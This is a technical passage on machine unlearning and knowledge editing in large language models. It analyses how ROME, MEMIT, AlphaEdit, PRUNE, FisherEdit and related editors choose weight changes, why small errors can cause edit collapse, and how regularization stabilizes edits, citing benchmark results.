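Their practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG (OG stands for orthogonal gradient), alternates between two steps. It computes the gradients for a few retained examples and takes the component of the weights perpendicular to all of them, θ⊥. It then applies the change

Δ = −θ⊥ / (1 + λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty on Δ. With λ = 0 it removes the whole component, and with λ = 2 it removes a third, which would take (2, 3) to (2, 2). An ordinary training step on retained data then repairs any damage to the fit. The algorithm increases λ over time, so the changes become more cautious.

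Block and colleagues tested it on three small tasks. In one, they trained a network on 50 points from a sine curve and 5 bad points at a height of 1.5, then tried to remove the influence of the bad points. The table shows the median, over 20 trials, of the largest distance between the network's output and the sine curve.

| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the bad points | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
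| Training on the good points | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Training on the good points with noise | 3.63 | 2.54 | 1.35 |
| Training on the good points plus ascent on the bad | 3.70 | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Training on the good points with a penalty on weight size | 3.38 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| MinNorm-OG | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

MinNorm-OG did best at every length, and the figures for gradient ascent show that it can end up far from any sensible answer. Even so, 0.84 is a large error for a curve that ranges from −1 to 1, since a network that always output zero would score 1. The errors are measured against the true curve, which a network retrained on only 50 points might also miss in places.

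One test used images of the digits 0 and 1 in two colors. In the retain set, each digit had its own color, and the forget set contained the images with the colors swapped. A model trained on all the images has to use shape, but one trained only on the retain set learns to use color, which is easier. Both models fit the retain set perfectly. Correct unlearning should therefore turn a model that classifies by shape into one that classifies by color. Block and colleagues measured this by how often the model's answer matched the color. With 1% of the retain set and five epochs, MinNorm-OG reached a median of 100%, compared with 90% for the best alternative and 50%, no better than chance, for gradient ascent. After ten epochs, two other methods also reached 100%.

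In the third test, the model had to predict both the object in an image and its color, and the retain set contained only gray images. A retrained model would predict gray for every image. MinNorm-OG had the best trade-off between predicting gray and recognizing objects, but on CIFAR-10 all the methods lost accuracy on the objects.

Block and colleagues' definition gives unlearning a definite target, but that target is the retrained model only if retraining would have found the simplest fit. Gradient descent finds the simplest fit for linear models that start from zero, but networks usually start from random weights. Suppose the two-weight model had started at (0.5, 0.7). Training on both examples would still have given (2, 3), but training on the retained example alone would have changed only the first weight and given (2, 0.7). The developer can't work out the 0.7 from the trained weights,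 so reproducing the retrained model would require a record of the starting weights as well as the retained data.

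## How small errors become large weight changes

Even when the data determine a single weight change, small errors in the data can make that change very wrong. Such errors are always present, because the keys, the values and C0 are all estimates. How much they matter depends on the singular values of the matrices the editor must invert.

### Dividing by small singular values

Take a singular value σ of the edit keys K1. It comes with a unit vector w, which gives each edit a weight, and a unit vector u, which is a direction among keys, such that K1w = σu. An exact edit satisfies ΔK1 = E. Multiplying both sides by w gives σΔu = Ew, so

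Δu = Ew/σ.

If an error changes Ew by 0.01, it changes Δu by 0.01 when σ is 1 and by 10 when σ is 0.001.

Similar edit keys produce small singular values. Suppose there are two inputs and one output, the edit keys are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), and both residuals are 1. The exact edit is (1, 0). If the second residual is 1.02 instead, the exact edit is (1, 2), so a 2% error in one residual more than doubles the length of the weight change.

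ROME also inverts C0, whose singular values are the squares of those of the preserved keys K0. If the keys from ordinary text are a tenth as strong along one direction as along another, C0⁻¹ multiplies an error along the weaker direction by a factor 100 times as large.

Real keys are much stronger in some directions than in others. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* reports that, for keys sampled from layer 8 of both LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-J, the top 1% of singular values made up over 23% of their sum. On average, a singular value in the top 1% was about 30 times as large as one in the remaining 99%. This figure doesn't give the smallest singular value, which sets the worst possible magnification. To derive limits on how fast weights grow over a run of edits, Liu and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues of the average kkᵀ stay above a fixed positive constant,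 so that no direction is too weak.

With a finite invertible matrix, the magnification always has a limit, so the problem is ill-conditioned rather than ill-posed in the strict sense. For a single edit, a standard inequality limits the length of ROME's weight change to

(κ + 1)/(2√κ)

times that of the shortest exact edit, where κ is the condition number of C0. In the report's main two-input example, κ is 100 and the limit is 5.05, which ROME's edit reaches. For large κ the limit is about half the condition number of K0.

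Errors in the keys can make the edit change discontinuously. Suppose the edit keys are (1, 0) and (1, ε), with residuals 1 and 0. The exact edit is (1, −1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. At ε = 0 the keys are identical but their residuals differ, so no exact edit exists, and the shortest least-squares edit is (0.5, 0). The facts about John Smith come close to this case because their keys were nearly identical.

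### A paraphrase as an error in the key

A paraphrase gives the edited layer a slightly different key from the one in the specification. In the main two-input example, the edit key was (1, 0.1) and the wanted change was 1. The table shows how much of that change each of the three exact edits produces for two other keys that each differ from the edit key by 0.05 in one input.

| Δ | Key (1, 0.05) | Key (0.95, 0.1) |
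|---|---|---|
| (0.990, 0.099), the shortest | 0.995 | 0.950 |
| (0.5, 5), ROME's | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| (0, 10) | 0.5 | 1 |

ROME's edit makes half of the change through the second input, which the preserved keys rarely use. If a paraphrase halves the second input, a quarter of the correction disappears. The edit that disturbs the preserved keys least may therefore not be the most robust to paraphrase.

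The most robust edit depends on how paraphrases shift the key. If a paraphrase shifts the key by δ, the output changes by Δδ, which is at most the length of Δ times the length of δ. The shortest edit therefore has the smallest worst-case change. But if paraphrases shift keys mostly along the directions that ordinary text uses strongly, in the same proportions as C0, the average squared error is proportional to ΔC0Δᵀ. ROME minimizes this quantity, so its edit would then be the most robust exact edit.

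In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2's keys for the subjects of 100 CounterFact facts with its keys for ten rephrasings of each subject's name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". They scored each new key k′ by kᵀC0⁻¹k′, scaled so that the original key k scores 1. This score corresponds to the share of ROME's change that reaches k′. Rephrasing generally lowered the score below 0.4, in some cases to the level of a random key. Adding a long unrelated passage lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

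The edits failed less often than one might expect from these scores. On 400 test facts, ROME succeeded on every edited prompt and on 61% of prompts with a rephrased subject. MEMIT succeeded on 99% and 73%, respectively. A partial change in the layer's output is presumably often enough to make the new answer the most likely.

An editor could compensate for a weak response by making a larger change to the value, but unrelated keys can also resemble the edit key. Yan and colleagues found that the key for Michael Jordan was very similar to the key for a passage about basketball ending in "Kobe", so a larger change would also affect that passage. They instead trained a small extra module to move the keys of rephrased subjects toward the edit key. With ROME, this raised success on rephrasings absent from the module's training from 63% to 76%, while locality fell from 96.1% to 94.6%.

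### When one edit breaks the model

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single ROME edit could push the perplexity of any of three language models above 1,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and an intact model scores below 100 on the same kind of test.

Two groups independently traced the problem to ROME's code: Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*. ROME's formula uses the same key k throughout, averaged over random openings. The released code used this average in some places and the key from the bare prompt, kᵘ, in others:

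Δ = (v − Wkᵘ)kᵀC0⁻¹ / (kᵀC0⁻¹kᵘ).

If the two keys match, the denominator is always positive and is close to zero only when the key is tiny, but if they differ, it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

In the two-input example, let the averaged key be (1, 0.1) as before, and let the bare key be (1, −0.09). The row kᵀC0⁻¹ is still (1, 10), but the denominator is now 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 instead of 2. For a residual of 1, the code returns Δ = (10, 100), which is 20 times ROME's intended edit. It changes the output for the bare key by 1, as required, but it shifts the output for each preserved key by 10 instead of 0.5.

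Yang and colleagues compared facts known to cause collapse with 1,000 other facts. The first two columns below give the average size of the denominator. The other columns give perplexity before editing, the highest perplexity after editing any of the collapse-causing facts with the original code, and the highest perplexity when the averaged key is used throughout.

| Model | Denominator, other facts | Denominator, collapse | Perplexity, no edit | Original code | Matching keys |
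|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapse-causing facts had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token in these models has no text before it, and its key looks very different from keys at later positions. Random openings move the subject away from the first position, so the averaged key differs greatly from the bare key. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did not collapse under the same edits because they add a special marker at the start of every text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama-2's problem cases, of which CounterFact contains only 21, involve subjects that end in a period, and their cause is still unexplained.

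Using one key consistently fixes the collapse and also improves ordinary edits. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, Gupta and colleagues found that using the averaged key throughout raised generality from 96.3% to 99.1% and locality from 75.8% to 80.6%. Using the bare key throughout raised them to 97.0% and 80.0%, so most of the gain in locality came from making the keys match.

However, the repaired method often failed to insert the facts that had caused the collapse. Its efficacy on them was 5% in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2. The test prompts began with the subject, so the edited layer received the unusual first-token key, and the edit barely changed its output. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the prompts, efficacy rose to 100%, 100% and 91%. The repair stopped the code from magnifying the mismatch, but the averaged key was still a poor estimate of the key the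 original prompts produced.

Later locate-then-edit methods do not appear to have this fault. For one edit, MEMIT's denominator is kᵀC0⁻¹k + λ, which is never smaller than λ. In single-edit tests by Yan and colleagues, MEMIT, EMMET and the repaired ROME all kept locality above 91%, though an average over 400 facts could hide a rare collapse. These methods can still break a model, but the reported failures come after many edits.

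Other editing methods can fail immediately for different reasons. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested KN, an older method that modifies individual neurons associated with a fact. A single edit reduced performance on all eight of their general tasks to nearly zero.

The ROME collapse is a clear example of a small denominator causing a huge weight change. But it is only weak evidence that editing a single fact is inherently unstable, because the formula Meng and colleagues derived rules out that denominator.

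### Whether the condition number explains the damage

Editing can also damage general abilities without any such coding error. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, attribute this to the condition number of the edited weight matrix. They consider a stored key k and value v, with Wk = v, and ask how far k would have to move for the edited matrix to return the same v. Perturbation theory gives an upper limit on this movement, relative to the length of k, and the limit grows with the condition number of W. They edited Llama-2 7B with three methods and found that the condition number rose rapidly. They conclude that each new edit can disturb existing knowledge more than the last.

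The sum of all the weight changes raised the largest singular value of W but hardly changed the smallest. The largest singular value of this sum rose from 7 after 10 edits to 58 after 200 with ROME, and from 7 to 935 with MEMIT.

Their remedy, PRUNE, therefore shrinks this sum. It leaves alone every singular value of the summed change that is no larger than σ_max, the largest singular value of the original W. It replaces any larger value s with

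σ_max + log_α(s) − log_α(σ_max),

where α controls how strongly the method shrinks large values. With σ_max = 10 and α = 2, for example, a singular value of 80 becomes 13. PRUNE then adds the reduced change to the original weights.

Ma and colleagues tested PRUNE with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an editor that trains a second network to produce weight changes. They measured mathematical reasoning, summarization, question answering and inference between sentences. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2's scores on these tasks fell almost to zero, but with PRUNE they stayed close to the unedited model's. PRUNE also helped preserve the edits. After 100 ROME edits to the definitions of concepts, it raised efficacy from 28% to 46% and locality from 6% to 64%. It helped much less with MEND, preserving general abilities for about 20 edits instead of 10.

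So shrinking the accumulated change works, at least for a few hundred edits, but the explanation is less convincing. The theorem keeps the value fixed and lets the key move, but when only one matrix changes in a running network, the earlier layers still supply the same key and the output shifts by Δk. That expression doesn't include the condition number of W, and the editor doesn't have to invert W. Instead, the conditioning of K1, C0 and their combinations in the update formulas magnifies errors in the specification.

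The step from the theorem to the condition number also requires the relevant part of the weight change to be smaller than the smallest singular value of W. Ma and colleagues report only that single edits are much smaller than W as a whole, and the largest singular value of W determines its overall size.

The condition number of W is an unreliable measure of damage to the layer. Reducing the smallest singular value almost to zero makes the condition number enormous, but changes the output for any key by no more than the singular value's original size times the key's length, which may be negligible. Conversely, multiplying W by a random rotation leaves every singular value unchanged, but the layer then returns vectors that have little to do with the right ones.

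Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, prove the second fact about singular values and use it to build an editor called MOSE. MOSE replaces W with RW, where R is a rotation or reflection, so the condition number cannot change. After 4,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MOSE had 99% efficacy and 90% locality, compared with 79% and 58% for PRUNE. MOSE chooses R to fit the new values while keeping the outputs for the preserved keys nearly unchanged. This choice must account for much of the success, because a random R would also keep the condition number constant.

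The damage from a weight change also depends on its direction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, added random changes of equal size to feed-forward matrices in LLaMA-3-8B, each time along a different group of input directions. Changes along the directions with the largest singular values sharply reduced performance on general language tasks, while changes along those with the smallest had little effect. The condition number depends only on the largest and smallest singular values and does not measure which inputs a change affects. If ordinary keys have large components along the leading directions of W, the disturbance ΔC0Δᵀ would predict the damage better, though this experiment did not test that.

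PRUNE's results don't show which explanation is right, because large accumulated changes raise both the size and the condition number of W, and PRUNE lowers both. For editors that add a change to W, a rising condition number is a useful warning sign, but the evidence suggests it is more likely a symptom of large weight changes than a cause of the damage. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the damage to feedback between growing weights and growing target values. They kept edits working for far longer than PRUNE did by resetting the length of each target value, without constraining the condition number.

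## How regularization chooses among weight changes

Regularization limits how much errors grow when computing an edit involves dividing by small singular values. Haltmeier and Nguyen describe it as first restricting the problem so that it has exactly one solution, then replacing the unstable inverse with a stable approximation. Both steps require preferring some solutions over others. Someone editing a network must therefore decide in advance which weight changes are likely to be harmless, and editing methods differ mainly in what they assume about this.

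### Three ways to stabilize an inversion

Suppose the task is to find x from Ax = y. Tikhonov regularization minimizes

‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x‖²,

so it accepts a worse fit in return for a shorter x. Along a direction in which A has the singular value σ, the exact solution divides the data by σ. The Tikhonov solution keeps only the fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of that result, which is close to 1 if σ² is much larger than λ and close to 0 if it is much smaller.

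Truncation instead keeps the exact solution along directions whose singular values exceed a cutoff c and sets the solution to zero along the others.

Early stopping regularizes by limiting the number of gradient steps, without an explicit penalty. It starts from x = 0 and repeats the step x ← x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax), where η is the step size. The solution converges faster along the strong directions, so stopping early leaves it close to zero along the weak ones.

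| Method | Fraction of the exact solution kept | Largest magnification of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 1 | 1/σ for the smallest σ |
| Tikhonov | σ²/(σ² + λ) | 1/(2√λ) |
| Truncation | 1 above the cutoff, 0 below | 1/c |
| Early stopping | 1 − (1 − ησ²)ᵗ | at most √(ηt) |

The equations x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ + 1.0001x₂ = 2.0001 show how regularization stabilizes a solution. Changing 2.0001 to 2.0002 moves the exact solution from (1, 1) to (0, 2). Tikhonov regularization with λ = 0.0001 gives (1, 1) to within 0.0001 in both cases, and its solution fits the altered data with an error of about 0.0001.

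Haltmeier and Nguyen point out that early stopping and similar numerical techniques regularize a problem even when researchers don't intend or notice it. ROME's search for a target value is one such case, because it stops after at most 20 gradient steps.

### MEMIT's penalty and the share of an edit it achieves

For a single row of Δ, MEMIT's penalty λ‖ΔK0‖² equals λΔC0Δᵀ, so it is Tikhonov regularization with length weighted by C0 instead of the ordinary length ‖Δ‖. Using this penalty assumes that a weight change is harmless to the extent that it does not change the outputs for the sampled keys.

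A change of variables turns the weighted problem into the ordinary one. Let C0^(1/2) be the symmetric positive matrix whose square is C0, and replace Δ by ΔC0^(1/2) and k by C0^(−1/2)k. Their product is still Δk, and the penalty becomes the ordinary squared length. A single key has only one singular value, its length, and the rescaled key has squared length kᵀC0⁻¹k. The Tikhonov fraction is then the factor by which MEMIT shrinks ROME's edit:

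Δk = e · s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC0⁻¹k / λ.

This s includes the division by λ, unlike the s used earlier to compare MEMIT with ROME. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* calls s the "editability" of an edit and proves the same formula for stabilized ROME, AlphaEdit and its own editor, GEDIT, each with its own version of s. Liu and Wu (2026), in *MetaKE*, also derive the factor and call the loss "spectral suppression". The change of variables shows that the factor is a Tikhonov fraction, though neither paper presents it as one.

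In the main two-input example, kᵀC0⁻¹k is 2 and the wanted change is 1. The table shows what MEMIT does at different strengths.

| λ | s | Share of the change achieved | Δ | Disturbance ΔC0Δᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ROME) | – | 1 | (0.5, 5) | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.95 | (0.476, 4.76) | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | (0.333, 3.33) | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.17 | (0.083, 0.83) | 0.01 |

The disturbance is proportional to the square of the fraction of the edit achieved, so making only 95% of the edit reduces the disturbance by about 10%.

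*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* notes that its theorem doesn't extend directly to batches, because edits can conflict. The Tikhonov view gives a version that does, but it applies to combinations of edits rather than individual edits. Each singular value σ of C0^(−1/2)K1 corresponds to one weighted combination of the edits, and MEMIT achieves a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of the change requested for that combination.

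With edit keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), raising the second residual from 1 to 1.02 changed the exact edit from (1, 0) to (1, 2). If C0 is the identity matrix and λ = 0.01, the same error changes MEMIT's edit only from (0.995, 0.005) to (1.005, 0.015). MEMIT achieves 99.5% of what the two requested edits have in common but only 0.5% of the difference between them. That is desirable if the difference is an error, but not if the two edits are meant to do different things.

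Weighting by C0 also leaves a gap, since it allows large changes along any direction that the sampled keys rarely use. ROME's edit in the example shifted the output for a hypothetical computer-code key, (0, 1), by 5. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, add an ordinary Tikhonov penalty to MEMIT's objective, which becomes

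‖ΔK1 − E‖² + λ‖ΔK0‖² + λₙ‖Δ‖².

The extra term has the same effect as adding a constant to every eigenvalue of C0. If that constant is 0.1, the exact edit in the example becomes (0.909, 0.909). It shifts the code key by 0.9 instead of 5, but the disturbance to the sampled keys rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The plain penalty therefore gives some protection when the sample is unrepresentative.

### AlphaEdit's projection

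AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's graded penalty with a cutoff. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, compute the eigenvectors of C0, which are directions among keys, and the eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the preserved keys use each direction. They discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01, and P projects onto the rest. With a strength λ on the last term, the objective is

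‖ΔPK1 − E‖² + ‖ΔPKp‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²,

where Kp contains the keys of earlier edits. The method adds ΔP to the weights. It assumes that changes along the remaining directions do no harm to the preserved keys, so it can leave out MEMIT's ‖ΔK0‖² term.

ΔPK0 would be exactly zero if every eigenvalue below the cutoff were zero. Those eigenvalues are only close to zero, so a weight change along their directions can disturb the preserved keys by as much as 0.01‖ΔP‖². Fang and colleagues conclude that editing leaves the model's output on preserved knowledge unchanged, but this is only approximately true, and only when the weight change is small.

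In the two-input example, C0 has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, so the projection leaves only the second input. The exact edit is then (0, 10), which disturbs the preserved keys twice as much as ROME's.

A projection is an extreme case of a penalty. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* proves that as the penalty on a chosen set of directions grows without limit, the update approaches one that avoids those directions. Ordinary truncation limits the magnification of errors by dropping directions in which the data are weak. AlphaEdit's projection instead drops directions in which the preserved keys are strong, and much of the edit key may lie along them. The edit must then use the shorter key Pk, so the shortest exact edit has length ‖e‖/‖Pk‖.

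In the example, the projection reduces the norm of the key from about 1 to 0.1 and increases the norm of the smallest exact edit from about 1 to 10. So the projection can make the inversion less stable, and the term λ‖ΔP‖² has to stabilize it. But with that term, a single edit achieves only the fraction kᵀPk/(kᵀPk + λ) of its residual, which in the example is 91% if λ = 0.001 and 1% if λ = 1.

Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with other methods by making 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The table gives percentages.

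| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran these tests and got nearly the same scores. On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, locality fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. AlphaEdit clearly improves on MEMIT here, but it changed the answers on about a fifth of neighboring facts in LLaMA-3, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee of preservation. Suresh and Hariharan point out that the guarantee covers only one fixed sample of preserved keys, and they saw performance decline after about 5,000 edits.

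The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because AlphaEdit differs from the original MEMIT in other ways, including its penalty on changes to earlier edits. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* added that penalty to MEMIT and made 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B in batches of 200. On ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, this version of MEMIT had better generality than AlphaEdit (83.0% against 78.1%) and slightly better locality.

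### Removing the projection

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEdit's projection P in *FisherEdit*. In Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions exceeded AlphaEdit's default cutoff, so P was almost the identity matrix and barely altered the weight changes. When they removed the projection, efficacy, generality and locality stayed nearly the same over most of the range of λ.

Weak regularization made all three scores collapse. With λ = 0.00001, new weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on. At 0.0001 they spiked sharply but temporarily, and from 0.001 upward they stayed bounded. This may be because the projection puts no limit on the length of a single edit, while the penalty limits it to ‖e‖/(2√λ).

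Yang and colleagues also lowered the cutoff so that the projection removed more directions. Locality improved, but efficacy and generality fell sharply. They explain that the removed directions also carry information the edit needs, and conclude that regularization, not the projection, accounts for most of AlphaEdit's robustness.

The projection looks more useful in their other results. The table shows scores on Llama-3-8B after about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The plain penalty is AlphaEdit's objective without the projection P.

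| Method | λ | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1 | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 75.0 |
| Plain penalty | 0.001 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |
| FisherEdit | 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

At λ = 0.001, AlphaEdit's locality is 2.7 points higher with the projection than without it. Each result comes from a single run, but AlphaEdit's locality varied by only about 0.3 points when Yang and colleagues repeated their test with three random seeds.

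A stronger projection can also prevent collapse over a long series of edits. GEDIT removes the leading directions that together account for a chosen share of the variation in ordinary keys. For a share of 90%, it removes 9,104 of the 14,336 directions in LLaMA-3-8B. When *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* used this kind of projection in AlphaEdit, the projection prevented a complete collapse over 10,000 edits made one at a time, and final efficacy was 78%.

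λ does not need precise tuning once it is large enough to prevent collapse. Yang and colleagues varied AlphaEdit's λ from 0.001 to 1 on three models and report that its average score moved by at most 0.81 points, but their figures for Qwen2.5-7B show a shift of 1.56. That is still small for a thousandfold change in λ.

### Protecting the weights that matter most

FisherEdit drops both the projection and the preserved keys. It penalizes each weight separately, according to how much the model's predictions depend on it:

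‖ΔK1 − E‖² + ‖ΔKp‖² + λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ².

To estimate Fᵢⱼ, Yang and colleagues run the model on 1,000 exam questions from the MMLU dataset, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ for each question, and average the squared gradients. A large value means that small changes to this weight strongly affect the loss. FisherEdit therefore relies on the assumption that weights that hardly matter for answering these questions are safe to change.

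The justification comes from KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's predicted probabilities are from the original ones. For a small weight change, the divergence is approximately ½uᵀFu, where u is the vector of Δ's entries and F is the Fisher information matrix. F is far too large to compute for a language model, so FisherEdit uses only its diagonal.

Unlike MEMIT's penalty, FisherEdit's takes the later layers into account. FisherEdit can also change the direction of an edit, because it shrinks entries of the residual more when they depend on sensitive weights. MEMIT and AlphaEdit shrink every entry of a single edit's residual by the same factor.

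A penalty that keeps only the diagonal doesn't account for how changes to different weights can cancel. For example, if the preserved key is (1, 1), the penalty is the same for the weight changes (1, −1) and (1, 1), even though the first has no effect on the key's output and the second shifts it by 2.

FisherEdit had the best average score on CounterFact for all three models in the main comparison, but the margins over AlphaEdit were small. When Yang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 test with three seeds, FisherEdit's generality was 92.7% and AlphaEdit's was 90.2%, while their locality was nearly equal at 73.9% and 73.8%. The gain was larger on RippleEdits, a benchmark that also checks whether an edit preserves other facts about its subject. There, FisherEdit raised locality in Olmo-3-7B from 33.4% to 42.3%. Preparing FisherEdit's penalty took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours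 for AlphaEdit's projection.

The sensitivity estimates seem to help somewhat. Replacing them with random numbers lowered generality from 91.3% to 85.7%. Using 50 exam questions instead of 1,000 had little effect, and re-estimating sensitivities after every batch did not help.

### Stopping the search for a target value

The methods above regularize Δ after the editor has chosen a target value, but an editor can also regularize the target itself. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradient search for the target raises the new fact's probability too much. On average, Llama-3-8B assigned a probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in training and 0.99 to facts inserted by EMMET, the batch version of ROME.

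The proposed remedy, Most-Probable Early Stopping, ends the search as soon as the new answer is the model's most likely next token after every random opening. This assumes that the model needs no more confidence than that in a new fact, and that a target closer to the original value does less damage. For a single edit, Δ is proportional to the residual, so halving the residual cuts the disturbance to a quarter.

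The table compares each method on Llama-3-8B without and with early stopping. The probabilities are averages over 1,000 facts edited one at a time, and the percentages come from tests after 10,000 edits made in batches of 100.

| Method | Probability of the new answer | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 0.99 → 0.61 | 85.0 → 93.0 | 75.1 → 86.1 | 49.1 → 55.7 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 → 0.41 | 49.7 → 65.8 | 49.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 50.3 |
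| AlphaEdit | 0.75 → 0.33 | 72.7 → 88.4 | 63.4 → 82.1 | 52.9 → 56.5 |

Early stopping made the edits more successful, presumably because each edit did less damage to earlier ones. It also cut the time per edit by 39% to 76%, depending on the method and model.

Early stopping did not help everywhere. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, efficacy fell from 94.0% to 91.4% and generality from 79.9% to 73.7%. New answers had an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.39 for facts the model already knew. This is probably because the two kinds of regularization compound. Early stopping produces a target that barely makes the new answer the most likely one, and MEMIT's penalty then limits the weight update so that it achieves only part of the change.

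Liu and Wu fault these editors in general for choosing a target without accounting for how much of it the penalty will allow. Their method, MetaKE, estimates the penalty's effect during the search and adjusts the target accordingly. But a target set far enough away can cancel the penalty. If the residual given to MEMIT is (1 + s)/s times the original, a single edit is identical to ROME's. MetaKE's search therefore also penalizes changes to unrelated answers and distance from the initial target.

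### Choosing the regularization strength

Values of λ are not comparable across methods. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* gives the usual setting as 15,000 for MEMIT and 10 for AlphaEdit, but the share of an edit that MEMIT achieves depends on kᵀC0⁻¹k/λ, while AlphaEdit's depends on kᵀPk/λ. The best value also varies with the model and dataset. The table shows GEDIT's results with fixed strengths for CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B. Locality here is the percentage of unrelated prompts on which the correct answer is the model's top choice, a stricter test than the usual one.

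| λ | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 66.1 | 72.8 | 76.3 | 71.1 | 38.6 |
| Generality | 41.2 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 58.1 | 27.4 |
| Locality | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 16.7 |

Stronger regularization steadily improves locality, but efficacy is highest at intermediate strengths. MEMIT with protection for earlier edits scored zero on all three measures for λ up to 20,000 and reached 40% efficacy at 50,000.

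In the inverse-problem literature, the choice of regularization parameter usually depends on the noise level δ, an upper limit on the distance between the measured data and the exact data. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of rules for this choice. A priori rules use only δ, a posteriori rules use δ and the data, and heuristic rules use only the data.

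The discrepancy principle is an a posteriori rule for choosing λ. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) defines it as picking the largest λ for which the misfit between the solution and the data stays below τδ, where δ is the noise level and τ is a constant slightly above 1. Fitting the data more closely than their accuracy would mean fitting the noise. For a single MEMIT edit, the misfit is ‖e‖/(1 + s). In the two-input example, if the wanted change of 1 is accurate to within about 0.1, the principle gives λ ≈ 0.22, and the edit achieves 90% of the change. λ = 1 would be appropriate if the error could be as large as a third.

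The L-curve is a heuristic for choosing λ. One solves the problem for many values of λ and plots the size of each solution against its misfit on logarithmic scales. The curve is often L-shaped, and beyond its corner a slightly better fit requires a much larger solution. The method cannot help with a single MEMIT edit, because the misfit and the weighted size of Δ trade off linearly, which produces no such corner on logarithmic scales. A batch with a wide range of singular values could produce a corner.

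GEDIT sets λ separately for each edit. Applied to MEMIT, its rule is

λ = kᵀC0⁻¹k / c,

so that s equals a chosen constant c and every single edit achieves the same share, c/(1 + c), of its residual. For c = 2, this gives λ = 1 in the two-input example. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* applied the rule with c = 1.25 to other editors for 10,000 edits to GPT-J. Efficacy rose from 27% to 78% for MEMIT with protection for earlier edits, and from 55% to 78% for EMMET, but hardly changed for AlphaEdit.

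The rule doesn't use a noise level, but it gives the same λ as the discrepancy principle with the allowed misfit fixed at 1/(1 + c) of the residual. With c = 2, the editor in effect treats a third of every requested change as error. The developer still has to choose c, though a single value of c seems to work across more models and methods than a single value of λ.

With a fixed λ, a single MEMIT edit can disturb the preserved keys by at most ‖e‖²/(4λ), whatever its key. GEDIT's rule loses this bound because it relaxes the penalty for edits whose keys lie along heavily used directions, which are the edits that disturb the preserved keys most. GEDIT compensates by removing the most heavily used directions first.

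### What counts as noise in an edit

Using the discrepancy principle properly requires an estimate of the noise level δ, and none of these editors has one. A scanner's noise is the difference between its readings and those of a perfect scanner. An edit has no single correct target value to compare against, because many different values can produce the wanted answer.

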